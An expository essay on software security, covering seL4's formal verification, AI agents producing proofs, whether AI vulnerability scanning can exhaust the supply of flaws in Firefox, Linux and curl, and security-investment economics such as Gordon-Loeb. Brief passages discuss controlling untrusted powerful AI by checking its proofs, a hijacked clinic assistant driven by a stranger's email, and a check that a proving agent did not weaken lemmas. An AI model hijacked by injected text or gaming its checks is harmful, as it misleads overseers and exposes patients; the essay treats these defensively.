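The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices, so an attacker who takes it over can usually get past every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does only these basic jobs and leaves others, such as storing files, to ordinary programs. This helped keep it small enough to verify.

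The researchers wrote a specification of what the kernel should do in response to each request. They then proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. They completed this proof in 2009, and have since added others:

- The specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, so a program cannot change or read data without the right to do so.
- On some processors, the machine code does what the C code says. Thompson's corrupt compiler could not slip a secret password into the kernel unnoticed, because an automatic tool checks the compiler's output against the source.

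The seL4 project points out that the proofs also rule out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. Not every proof applies to every processor and configuration, so an owner has to check which ones cover the version in use.

This took a great deal of work. According to *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. By 2015, new features and further proofs had increased it to around 500,000 lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) puts the original effort at about 20 person-years. At the same rate per verified line, verifying curl's 185,000 lines would take almost 500 person-years.

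seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to hold on a real machine. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code, on ARM processors, are correct.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, has loaded the kernel correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, such as some network cards, do not overwrite the kernel.
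- For the confidentiality proof only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The seL4 project admits that the last assumption is false. A program may still extract a secret by timing operations, as in the Spectre attacks, and the proof doesn't cover such timing channels.

The project nevertheless maintains that assumptions "are not limitations or problems". A reviewer of seL4 can concentrate on a short list of specific questions instead of worrying about every line, as a reviewer of an ordinary kernel must. This argument is good for the boot code, which somebody can read in a few days, but weaker for the hardware, because a computer's owner can't inspect the processor's design. The researchers are trying to shorten the list. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on preventing timing leaks and on a more detailed hardware model,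 along with a proof for a version that runs on several processor cores.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Proofs took much less work to produce in 2025 and 2026. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of F*, a language for verified programs, dates the change to late 2025, when new models began to work well inside coding agents. Coding agents are AI systems that can read and edit files and run other programs.

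Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) ran the largest measured test in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*. They used Iris, a library of mathematical results for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Experts find these proofs hard, and a single one can take days. Kan and colleagues deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris but kept the statements. They then asked an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 to prove the lemmas again without internet access.

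Each attempt went to Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step. If Coq rejected a step, the agent received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. A second check made sure that the agent hadn't deleted or weakened the lemma. The agent proved every lemma, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of the model's time, with no human help after the start.

The original proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differ from the old ones. The agent also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it in Lean, another proof language. Nobody had yet published Lean proofs of these lemmas, though versions of the same results existed in Coq. Kan and colleagues didn't measure how long human experts would have taken, so the exact time saved is unknown. Human experts had also already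 done a large part of the work by breaking the theory into 4,257 manageable statements.

Other projects offer rougher comparisons with human work:

- Lean (2026) reports that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for a smart-contract language in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI.
- *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours with AI, when a comparable one had taken its author several months by hand. Some of the saving may have come from the author's earlier practice.
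- *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that an agent would need $0.9 million to $1.8 million in fees to prove seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals, at $12.60 each. If a proof engineer costs $200,000 a year, the original 20 person-years would cost $4 million. The estimate assumes that the agent succeeds on every goal, whereas the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved at most 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4.

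Agents have more trouble when they have to both write a whole program and prove it correct. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, satisfied 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the projects within the 90-minute limit. No agent finished the hardest ten. The missing proofs usually depended on a general fact about the whole program that the agent never found. A program with 87 percent of its proofs is still unverified where proof is hardest, though some agents ran out of time and newer models may do better.

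AI could also reduce the work of keeping a proof up to date. The software consultancy Tweag (2026) counts this work among the biggest burdens of formal proof, because a small change to the program can break proofs in many places. A project like curl, which merges about 11 changes a day, could hardly keep a proof current by hand. If agents can repair most broken proofs overnight, verification becomes a realistic option for software that changes often.

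### Specifications that are wrong or missing

Cheaper proofs don't help if the specification leaves something out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Tobias Philipp supervised an AI agent as it wrote 77,700 lines of security software. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 facts about the code, and supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying the code by hand. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

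People who favour verification reply that a specification is much shorter than the program, so people can check it more carefully. seL4's simplest specification has about 3,000 lines. Reviewers still miss errors. Ye and colleagues checked every specification in their benchmark by hand, then found more errors when they let agents report any specification they could prove impossible to satisfy. This method cannot catch a specification that is wrong but possible to satisfy. If the clinic's specification says only that a cancelled booking must disappear, for example, a program that deletes every booking satisfies it.

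Most software has no formal specification. The clinic's vendor probably has a manual, some tests and some customer complaints. Eliminating SQL injection or memory errors doesn't require a formal specification, since the same rules apply to every program. The vendor could also specify one important property, such as that no patient's account ever receives another patient's booking, and leave the rest of the software unproved. This is much less work than specifying everything, and it covers the failure patients would mind most.

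### Proposals for AI systems with guarantees

A language model is harder to specify. It consists of billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training, and nobody has a short statement of what counts as a correct reply to every possible email. Some researchers nevertheless want to build AI systems with formal guarantees.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to keep control of very capable AI. Because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, they proposed that people could let a powerful AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, then check the proof with a small program they do trust. Kan and colleagues relied on the same principle when they used Coq to check the agent's work. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested extracting what a trained model has learned and rewriting it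 as ordinary code that people could verify, but nobody has done this for a large language model.

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The proof may establish only that the chance of harm is below some limit.

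The hardest part is probably the world model. seL4's proofs need a model of a processor, which engineers designed and documented. A proof that the clinic's assistant never harms a patient would need a model of how patients respond to advice, and no one knows how to write one. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs concern symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough to get strong guarantees about it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that people could start with narrow uses for which good models exist.

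The clinic could have a narrow guarantee without waiting for this research. The vendor could verify the ordinary program that carries out the language model's requests, rather than the model itself, and prove that the program sends each booking only to the patient's own address. The proof would hold even if a stranger's email had taken over the model completely. The assistant could still send a patient the wrong advice about her medicine, because the specification covers only where bookings may go.

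## Does finding and fixing flaws use up the supply?

Like most software companies, the vendor of the clinic's booking software will look for flaws and fix the ones it finds. It will probably never prove the program correct. How much safer these fixes make the program depends on how many flaws remain. If the program had 200 vulnerabilities and the vendor fixed 190, an attacker might search for a long time without success. If it had 200,000, fixing 190 would make almost no difference.

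A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when attackers can first use it. In *The zero-days are numbered*, a 2026 post about the Firefox web browser, Mozilla argues that a program's defects are finite and that AI will soon let defenders find all of them. Other engineers think there are so many defects, or that new ones appear so quickly, that nobody will ever find them all.

### A million bugs and two searchers

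Ross Anderson made the best-known argument for the pessimistic view in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. In his example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to keep him out, has the source code and the support of government laboratories and allied agencies, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

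In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs. Paddy, the attacker, finds about one a year, while Brian, the defender, finds about 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the total, so after a year there is about a 1 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. He would need almost 70 years of testing to have an even chance. Anderson concluded that even an attacker with modest resources can break anything large and complex.

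The conclusion depends on the bugs vastly outnumbering those Brian can find. Tools that let both men search a thousand times faster would greatly help Brian, the defender, if he searched for a year and fixed everything he found before Paddy started. Brian's chance of missing any particular bug would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so about 45 of the million bugs would remain. Paddy would get a million hours of testing in his year, but his chance of finding even one of the 45 would be less than 5 percent.

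Mozilla similarly argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expensive human effort on finding a single flaw, while defenders had to cover the whole program. If machines can cheaply find every flaw that a person can, defenders can afford to cover the whole program. But Brian gains the advantage only if his fixes reach the army's computers before Paddy starts searching.

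Anderson also assumed that the two searches are independent, so that a bug Brian finds is no more likely than any other to be found by Paddy. Real searchers often find the same flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others and people use similar tools. If Paddy had only a weaker copy of Brian's tools, he might find nothing that Brian hadn't already fixed. He would need a different method, because spending more hours with the same tools would hardly help.

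### What more searching buys

In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after its owners have used it for a long time and fixed every bug that caused a failure. A bug that causes failures at an average rate of r per hour has a probability of e^(−rT) of causing none in T hours, and so of staying in the program. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore r × e^(−rT).

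This contribution is small for a bug that causes frequent failures, because somebody will almost certainly have found it. It is also small for a very rare bug, because the bug hardly ever causes a failure. The contribution is largest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.72. A program that started with N bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(eT), whatever the mix of common and rare bugs. If it started with 100 bugs and has run for 10,000 hours, the bound is one failure every 272 hours. Running it for another 10,000 hours would halve the bound on the failure rate.

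The bound assumes that people will keep using the program as they did before, but attackers will use it differently. Ten years of patients booking appointments therefore provide little evidence about security, because they include very few hours of anyone searching for flaws as an attacker would.

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs to measure what more searching achieves. Twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time took far more machines, and each additional flaw might require doubling the number. At that rate, ten more flaws would take 1,024 times as many machines.

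Flaws also become harder for attackers to find. If a vendor has run a fuzzer on a thousand machines for a month, an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on two thousand will probably gain very little. Vendors therefore have good reason to use every tool that attackers have. But they learn nothing from a fuzzer about the flaws it cannot reach, and a new kind of tool may find those with little effort.

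### Estimating how many flaws remain

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software testers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of flaws in a program by having two teams search it separately.

Suppose one team finds 300 flaws and another finds 400, with 60 in common. The second team has found 60 of the first team's 300, or 20 percent. If its 400 flaws are also 20 percent of all the flaws in the program, the program had about 2,000. In general, N = n1 × n2 / m, where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of flaws each team found, and m is the number both found. Together the teams have found 640 different flaws, so an estimated 1,360 remain.

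The formula relies on the same assumption of independence as Anderson's calculation. If both teams use similar tools, they will tend to find the same easy flaws. Their overlap might then be 200 instead of 60, and the estimate would fall to 600, with only 100 flaws still to find. Yet the program might still have 2,000. A flaw that neither tool can detect never appears in either list, and the large overlap makes the two teams look more thorough than they are. (The error can also go the other way: if the teams divide the program between them, they will have little overlap and the estimate will be too high.)

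### Field data from before the AI tools

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used public vulnerability records to test whether people found fewer flaws in a product as it got older. He found no strong evidence that they did. He argued that if the supply of flaws wasn't shrinking, finding and publishing them might do more harm than good, because publication helps attackers and owners are slow to install fixes. His data were noisy, though, and could not rule out a slow decline.

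Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter got a clearer result in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by following one body of code. They studied seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful security reviews. They traced when the faulty code behind each vulnerability had entered the system, so they could separate old flaws from those that arrived with new features. The new flaws would otherwise hide any decline in the old ones.

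They found that 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities had been there when the study period began, and they found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The supply was running down slowly, since the median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years, even in a system with unusually careful developers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private stockpile. The underlying vulnerabilities stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of those in the stockpile. This roughly fits Anderson's picture, in which two searchers seldom find the same flaw. However, the exploits came from highly skilled people, who may have been working on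 flaws that were harder to find than most.

### Firefox, Linux and Microsoft in 2026

AI tools have sharply increased the number of flaws found. Mozilla's engineers first scanned Firefox with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 as a result. They then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in that evaluation. Mozilla says that in 2025 a single such flaw in a well-defended program would have caused serious alarm.

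Mozilla has found no kind of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. It also hasn't seen the model find any that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which it takes as a sign that later models won't reveal entirely new forms of flaw. Firefox's developers divided the browser into parts that people could reason about, so it is complex but, in Mozilla's words, "not arbitrarily complex".

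This is good evidence that AI has removed a shortage of expert labour, but weaker evidence that defenders are close to using up the supply of flaws. The scan with Opus 4.6 led to only 22 fixes, although at least some of the 271 flaws were probably already there. The 22 fixes were therefore a very poor measure of how many flaws were left, and the 271 may be too. Elite researchers who can find any kind of flaw have still missed thousands of individual flaws, and an equally good model may do the same.

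The number of vulnerabilities found in the Linux kernel has also depended on the search method. WeLiveSecurity (2026), the news site of the antivirus company ESET, describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his undergraduate students at Arizona State University. They began with a press report that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. The students found about 300 using older GPT models from OpenAI. The number rose to about 600 when they organised the models' work into a better sequence of steps, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities.

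The students' total rose by 700 because their method improved, not because the kernel had acquired that many new flaws. Each total was therefore only a minimum for the number of flaws in the kernel. The students found flaws faster than they could write them up and propose fixes, so the kernel's developers may not have checked all of them.

The overlap between Mythos's 479 vulnerabilities and the students' 1,000 would be more informative than either total. If 400 were in both sets, the capture-recapture formula would estimate about 1,200 vulnerabilities overall, most of them already found. If only 50 were in both, it would estimate about 9,600. WeLiveSecurity reports the two totals but not the overlap.

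Linux's developers now fix nearly 2,000 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) in each release, up from about 500, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), which relays a report on a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman. Most of the additional ones are minor, and they are often in old or obscure drivers, the code that operates particular devices. The kernel's developers also give a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security, so their count is high compared with other projects'.

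WeLiveSecurity counted 169 CVEs in Microsoft's monthly updates in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. Its count includes more than direct Microsoft CVEs, which made up only 208 of June's 571. Those 208 still exceed either April's or May's total, but four months are too few to establish a trend.

These increases can't show whether the supply of flaws is running out, because a new tool would produce a sudden rise in fixes whether it was quickly finding the last of a small supply or had just started on a huge one. A WeLiveSecurity article suggests that discovery may be heading for a peak, after which new finds would come only from improvements to the models, but it acknowledges that this may be misplaced optimism.

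There is better evidence that searchers are no longer independent. In April 2026, developers on a security mailing list discussed whether it still made sense to keep a flaw secret while preparing a fix. One argued that they should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Another had seen several groups report the same flaw while it was still being kept secret. Greg KH (2026) confirmed this for the Linux kernel in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writing that different groups were reporting the same flaw within a few days.

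These reports don't provide a rediscovery rate to compare with RAND's 5.7 percent a year, because nobody counted the flaws that only one group found. They do show that Anderson's assumption fails for at least some flaws. This helps defenders, since a flaw they find and fix is more likely to be one an attacker would have used. But a flaw they have found and not yet fixed is also more dangerous than it used to be. Capture-recapture becomes less reliable too, because two groups that use similar models will find many of the same flaws even if thousands of others remain.

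### The age of curl's flaws

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), proposes a test that doesn't require guessing how many flaws remain. Stenberg argues that if tools can find almost every flaw, the old ones should soon be gone. Any flaws found after that would be ones programmers had just introduced, so the age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero.

The age of flaws is worth measuring because it also determines how many flaws users are exposed to. If a project adds 12 vulnerabilities a year and each survives for eight years on average, it will contain about 96 at any time. If each survives for only a month, it will contain about one. The supply never runs out while people keep changing the code, but fixing flaws sooner can make it very small.

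Stenberg can apply the test to curl because he traces every confirmed vulnerability back to the change that introduced it. In December 2024, the 161 vulnerabilities in Stenberg's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) had a median age at discovery of 2,583 days, just over seven years. By July 2025 the median had fallen to about six years, and the average was about eight. Both had hardly changed a year later, when Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* put the median at more than six years and the average at more than eight.

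These figures cover every vulnerability in curl's history. The project had confirmed 206 by the end of June 2026, so the 18 it had just announced could not move the median very far. The ages of the newest finds are a better test.

curl fixed another 22 vulnerabilities in October 2026. Eight of them appear in a list from curl (2026) that shows which version introduced each flaw. The oldest of the eight dates from 2003 and the newest from 2024, and four were more than sixteen years old. The list includes only flaws that were already present in version 8.8.0, released in May 2024, so it leaves out more recent mistakes and can't give a typical age for all 22. Searchers do find recent mistakes too. curl's *CVE-2026-80229* describes a memory error that entered the program in 2025 and that the project fixed the next year. But flaws from 2003 were still turning up in October 2026, so curl had not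 passed Stenberg's test.

A better tool will find many old flaws at first, because there are more of them than new ones. The age of newly found flaws will therefore stay high, or even rise, while the tool rapidly reduces the number remaining. A fall in age would be good evidence that the old flaws were nearly gone, but if the age hasn't fallen after one year of better tools, that doesn't show that a vast number remain.

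The history of searches in curl gives a stronger reason for doubt:

- In October 2025, the project finished checking 809 possible issues from the AI tools of two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15 percent were real problems. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, thought that the project had made most of the easy fixes and that returns were diminishing.
- In early May 2026, Mythos found a single flaw in curl, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).
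- In early June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits finished a week of work on the code, apparently with OpenAI's models. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reports that this produced 22 issues, only one of which the project was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.
- Later in June, curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, a record for the project. One of them had been there since March 2001.
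- The 22 vulnerabilities fixed in October broke that record. They included one of high severity. curl had published only two others at that level since 2021, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

People using other tools found dozens more vulnerabilities in curl within six months of the Mythos result, which on its own might have suggested that curl was almost clean. Aisle alone has found 35 in a little over a year. One discovery also tends to lead to others. Three of the problems curl fixed in June involved a dot at the end of a host name, and Stenberg reports that whenever the project announces a fix, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby.

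The most recent scan looks more encouraging. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines important open-source programs, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

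If the scanner was as good as the tools before it, finding five minor vulnerabilities may mean that few serious ones were left. An Anthropic researcher had already used the same service to find the high-severity flaw in September. But curl's developers had also decided to be stricter about what they call a vulnerability. Across 2026, they had classed about 43 percent of reports as ordinary bugs, compared with 80 percent in this scan. Under their earlier standard, some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities. Monthly totals are no more reliable, because the project refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its exhausted developers could rest.

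This change of standard also complicates Mozilla's claim that defects are finite. A program's text is finite, but Stenberg describes an almost infinite number of ways to combine the options in libcurl, the version of curl that other programs use. AI tools keep finding combinations that do something unexpected, and someone has to decide whether a combination that no real program would use counts as a vulnerability. The supply of flaws may last indefinitely if every such combination counts, but it may be much smaller if only flaws that could harm a real user count.

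### Results that would settle the question

Stenberg is convinced that the flood of reports will end, but he doesn't know whether that will take six months or four years. In October 2026, he expected no decrease for at least several months.

A low number of known flaws in the latest release doesn't show that the supply has run out. The curl release with the most known vulnerabilities is version 7.34.0, from 2013, with 101 (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl mountain movie*). People who installed it when it came out could not have known about most of them, and some took more than twelve years to find. Recent releases have fewer known flaws partly because the project has fixed many old ones, and partly because people have had less time to find the new ones.

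The most direct test would be to keep a copy of the code from a certain date and scan it with each new generation of tools. Ozment and Schechter did something similar with OpenBSD's old code, though they had to wait years for people to report the flaws. Mozilla could take the code of Firefox 150, after the 271 fixes, and publish how many serious vulnerabilities each later model finds in it. Finding a handful with the next model and almost none with the one after would strongly support Mozilla's claim, while finding hundreds with each new model would count heavily against it. The result would be more convincing if the tools worked in different ways, since similar models could all miss the same flaws.

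A frozen copy of the software would show whether the old flaws were running out, but Stenberg's test is more useful for the current version, which users run and developers keep changing. If nearly all the vulnerabilities reported in curl over several releases are a few months old, and the project keeps the same standard for what counts as one, then its tools are catching mistakes almost as fast as its programmers make them. This could be prevented if AI writes so much code that people no longer understand how a program works, a possibility Mozilla itself raises. New flaws could then appear as fast as better tools find them, or faster.

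## The view that protection should stop where it costs more than it saves

Looking for flaws takes time and money whether or not they ever run out, and so does every extra lock, filter and approval step. People who take an economic view of security think an organisation should add protection only while each addition saves more than it costs.

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argues for this view by comparing computers with houses and banks. He points out that a safe deposit box protects valuables very well, but people use one only for things that they seldom need and that are expensive or hard to replace. They keep everything else at home, behind a lock that a determined burglar could get past. The lock deters casual thieves, and the police catch enough of the others to make burglary unattractive. Practical security, he writes, "balances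 the cost of protection and the risk of loss", and he defines the risk of loss as the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. In slides with the same title, Lampson (2016) shortens the advice to "buy only what you need".

Lampson uses the same reasoning to explain why most computers were still easy to attack after thirty years of research. Customers complained about poor security but wouldn't give up much money or convenience to improve it, which suggested to him that they weren't losing much. This is weak evidence, because customers may not know what they are losing and have little reason to count losses that fall on other people. Lampson says that nobody had accurate figures, since most victims kept quiet. He also treats national security differently, because the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish the attackers. A clinic may also struggle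 to get its attackers punished if they live abroad.

In *Good-Enough Security*, Sandhu cites cash machines as proof that the approach can work. Fraud is "nonzero but tolerable", banks work constantly to contain it, and customers are happy to use the machines. He doubts that security engineers in 2003 could have designed such a system, because they would still have been arguing about biometrics and buffer overflows. But he admits that his profession is "completely clueless" about how much security is good enough, and that business people and security people don't understand each other's fields. Banks have an advantage because they can measure their fraud losses and refund customers, whereas a clinic can't undo the harm to a patient whose employer has learned about her treatment.

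### Counting the users' time

Security also takes time from the people who have to put up with it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, tried to put a price on that time. About 180 million American adults were online, and he valued their time at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. Advice that takes each of them an hour a year to follow therefore costs $2.6 billion a year.

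He compared this with the losses from phishing, in which criminals use fake emails and websites to steal passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Even at the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes of a user's time. Anyone who spends longer than that each year checking web addresses loses more than the average user would lose to phishing, even if the checking works perfectly. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain.

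Herley thinks security experts go wrong by describing the worst case. About 0.37 percent of users fell for phishing each year, so a victim's loss was about 270 times the average loss per user. Users behave as if they know the average loss, even though experts warn them about the victim's loss.

He treats the total losses as the most that advice could save. But those losses occurred while some people were following the advice. If everybody had stopped, phishing might have become more profitable and more common. His argument is more convincing for small daily chores with no clear benefit, such as frequent password changes.

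The clinic can apply the same test to its AI assistant. Suppose the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and a receptionist takes 30 seconds to approve each one. The approvals take 100 minutes a day, or more than 400 hours in a working year, which costs over $8,000 at $20 an hour. On the economic view, the check is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much expected loss.

### Estimating a year's losses

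The US government was recommending sums of this kind by the 1970s. The National Bureau of Standards' *FIPS PUB 65* (1979), a guideline for federal computer centres, told agencies to choose safeguards by estimating their annual loss exposure. The usual name today is annual loss expectancy, and the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives the standard formula:

annual loss expectancy = asset value × share of the value lost in one incident × incidents per year

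Suppose the clinic's booking system is worth $500,000, an attack would destroy 40 percent of that value, and the clinic expects one such attack every ten years. One attack costs $200,000, so the annual loss expectancy is $20,000. A backup service that halves the damage saves $10,000 a year. The clinic should buy it for $6,000 a year but not for $15,000.

The formula gives the same result for very different risks. A loss of $20,000 every year and a loss of $2 million once a century both have an annual loss expectancy of $20,000, although only the second might close the clinic.

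Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, keeps more of this information. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst first describes one kind of incident precisely, such as criminals stealing patient records through a phishing email, and then estimates each part as a range:

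1. How often will someone try, and how likely is an attempt to succeed? If the clinic expects one to five serious attempts a year, and between 2 and 10 percent of attempts succeed, it will have a breach somewhere between once in fifty years and once in two.
2. What will a breach cost directly? This includes lost working time, investigation and repairs, perhaps $50,000 to $200,000.
3. How likely are other people to react in ways that cost more, and how much more? Patients may sue, or a regulator may impose a fine. These secondary losses are less certain but often larger.

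Analysts usually combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value at random from each range, works out the losses for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. If losses exceed $600,000 in 300 out of 10,000 imaginary years, the clinic has an estimated 3 percent chance of losing more than that in a year.

The FAIR standard lets analysts use data from any source, including experts' estimates, so the result is only as reliable as that data. Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, says in *Modelling cyber risk* that a modelled figure for a bank's loss from a cyber event is "at best, a guess". Giving the loss as a range at least shows the partner how uncertain the guess is.

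### The Gordon-Loeb model

An estimate of the risk doesn't tell the clinic how much to spend on reducing it. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the best-known method for working this out. It uses four quantities:

- v is the probability that an attack would succeed with the protection already in place.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks at all.
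- z is the amount of extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack would succeed after that spending.

Without extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z reduces it to S(z, v)L, so the organisation should choose z to make this net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security helps, but less than the one before. They also assume that no finite amount makes a vulnerable system perfectly secure.

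Suppose somebody is certain to attack the clinic this year, a breach would cost $1,000,000, and v is 0.4. Suppose also that S = v/(1 + z/100,000), so the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach. The clinic wants the lowest total of spending and expected loss:

| Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.40 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
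| $50,000 | 0.27 | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.20 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.13 | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 0.10 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The best amount to spend is $100,000. After the clinic has spent z dollars, the next dollar reduces the expected loss by 4/(1 + z/100,000)² dollars. The first dollar saves about $4, the dollar at $100,000 saves $1, and every dollar after that saves less than it costs. If the clinic spends $300,000, it is no better off on average than if it had spent nothing.

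Here the security threshold is a breach probability of 0.2, the point at which further protection stops paying for itself. Nobody at the clinic decided that a one in five chance of losing $1,000,000 was acceptable, and the threshold would move if the vendor changed its prices.

The result also depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb examine a second family of curves, S = v^(αz + 1), where α measures how effective the spending is. With α = 1/100,000 and the clinic's other figures unchanged, the best amount to spend is about $142,000, and the chance of a breach falls to 0.11.

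In this second family, with $400,000 at stake and the same α, the best spend is zero if v is below about 0.1, because the system is already fairly safe, and also if v is above about 0.7, because a small improvement costs too much. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company that wants to sell a division. So many people may know about the plan that watching all of them would cost more than it saved. An organisation that always protects its most vulnerable system first may therefore be wasting money.

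### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of curves, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The clinic expects to lose $400,000 without extra protection, so its ceiling is $147,000. The percentage applies to this expected loss, not to the $1,000,000 that a breach would cost. The clinic's best amount is below the ceiling, at $100,000, or 25 percent of the expected loss, which is the highest share possible for a curve of its exact type. People still use the ceiling as a benchmark, and the blog Active Cyber (2026) reports that an annual cybersecurity forum recently honoured the model.

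Two mathematicians, Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge, independently extended the result to all log-convex curves, as *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) explains. On a log-convex curve, each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The clinic's curve is of this kind, since the first $100,000 removes half of the risk and the second removes only a third of what is left. A short argument shows why the ceiling holds:

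1. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spend z. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so it removes a share 1/R of what remains.
2. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share. The original expected loss, vL, must therefore have been at least R × e^(z/R), which means that z is at most R × ln(vL/R).
3. That expression is largest when R = vL/e, where it equals vL/e. So z can't be more than vL/e.

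The ceiling can fail if later dollars remove a larger share of the risk than earlier ones. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but require spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Suppose the clinic could remove its risk completely for $400,000, and the chance of a breach on the way there is 0.4 × (1 − z/400,000)². The first $200,000 removes three quarters of the risk, and the second removes all the rest. The best spend is $200,000, or half of the expected loss. (This curve is the limiting case of Willemson's examples, which come as close to it as one likes.)

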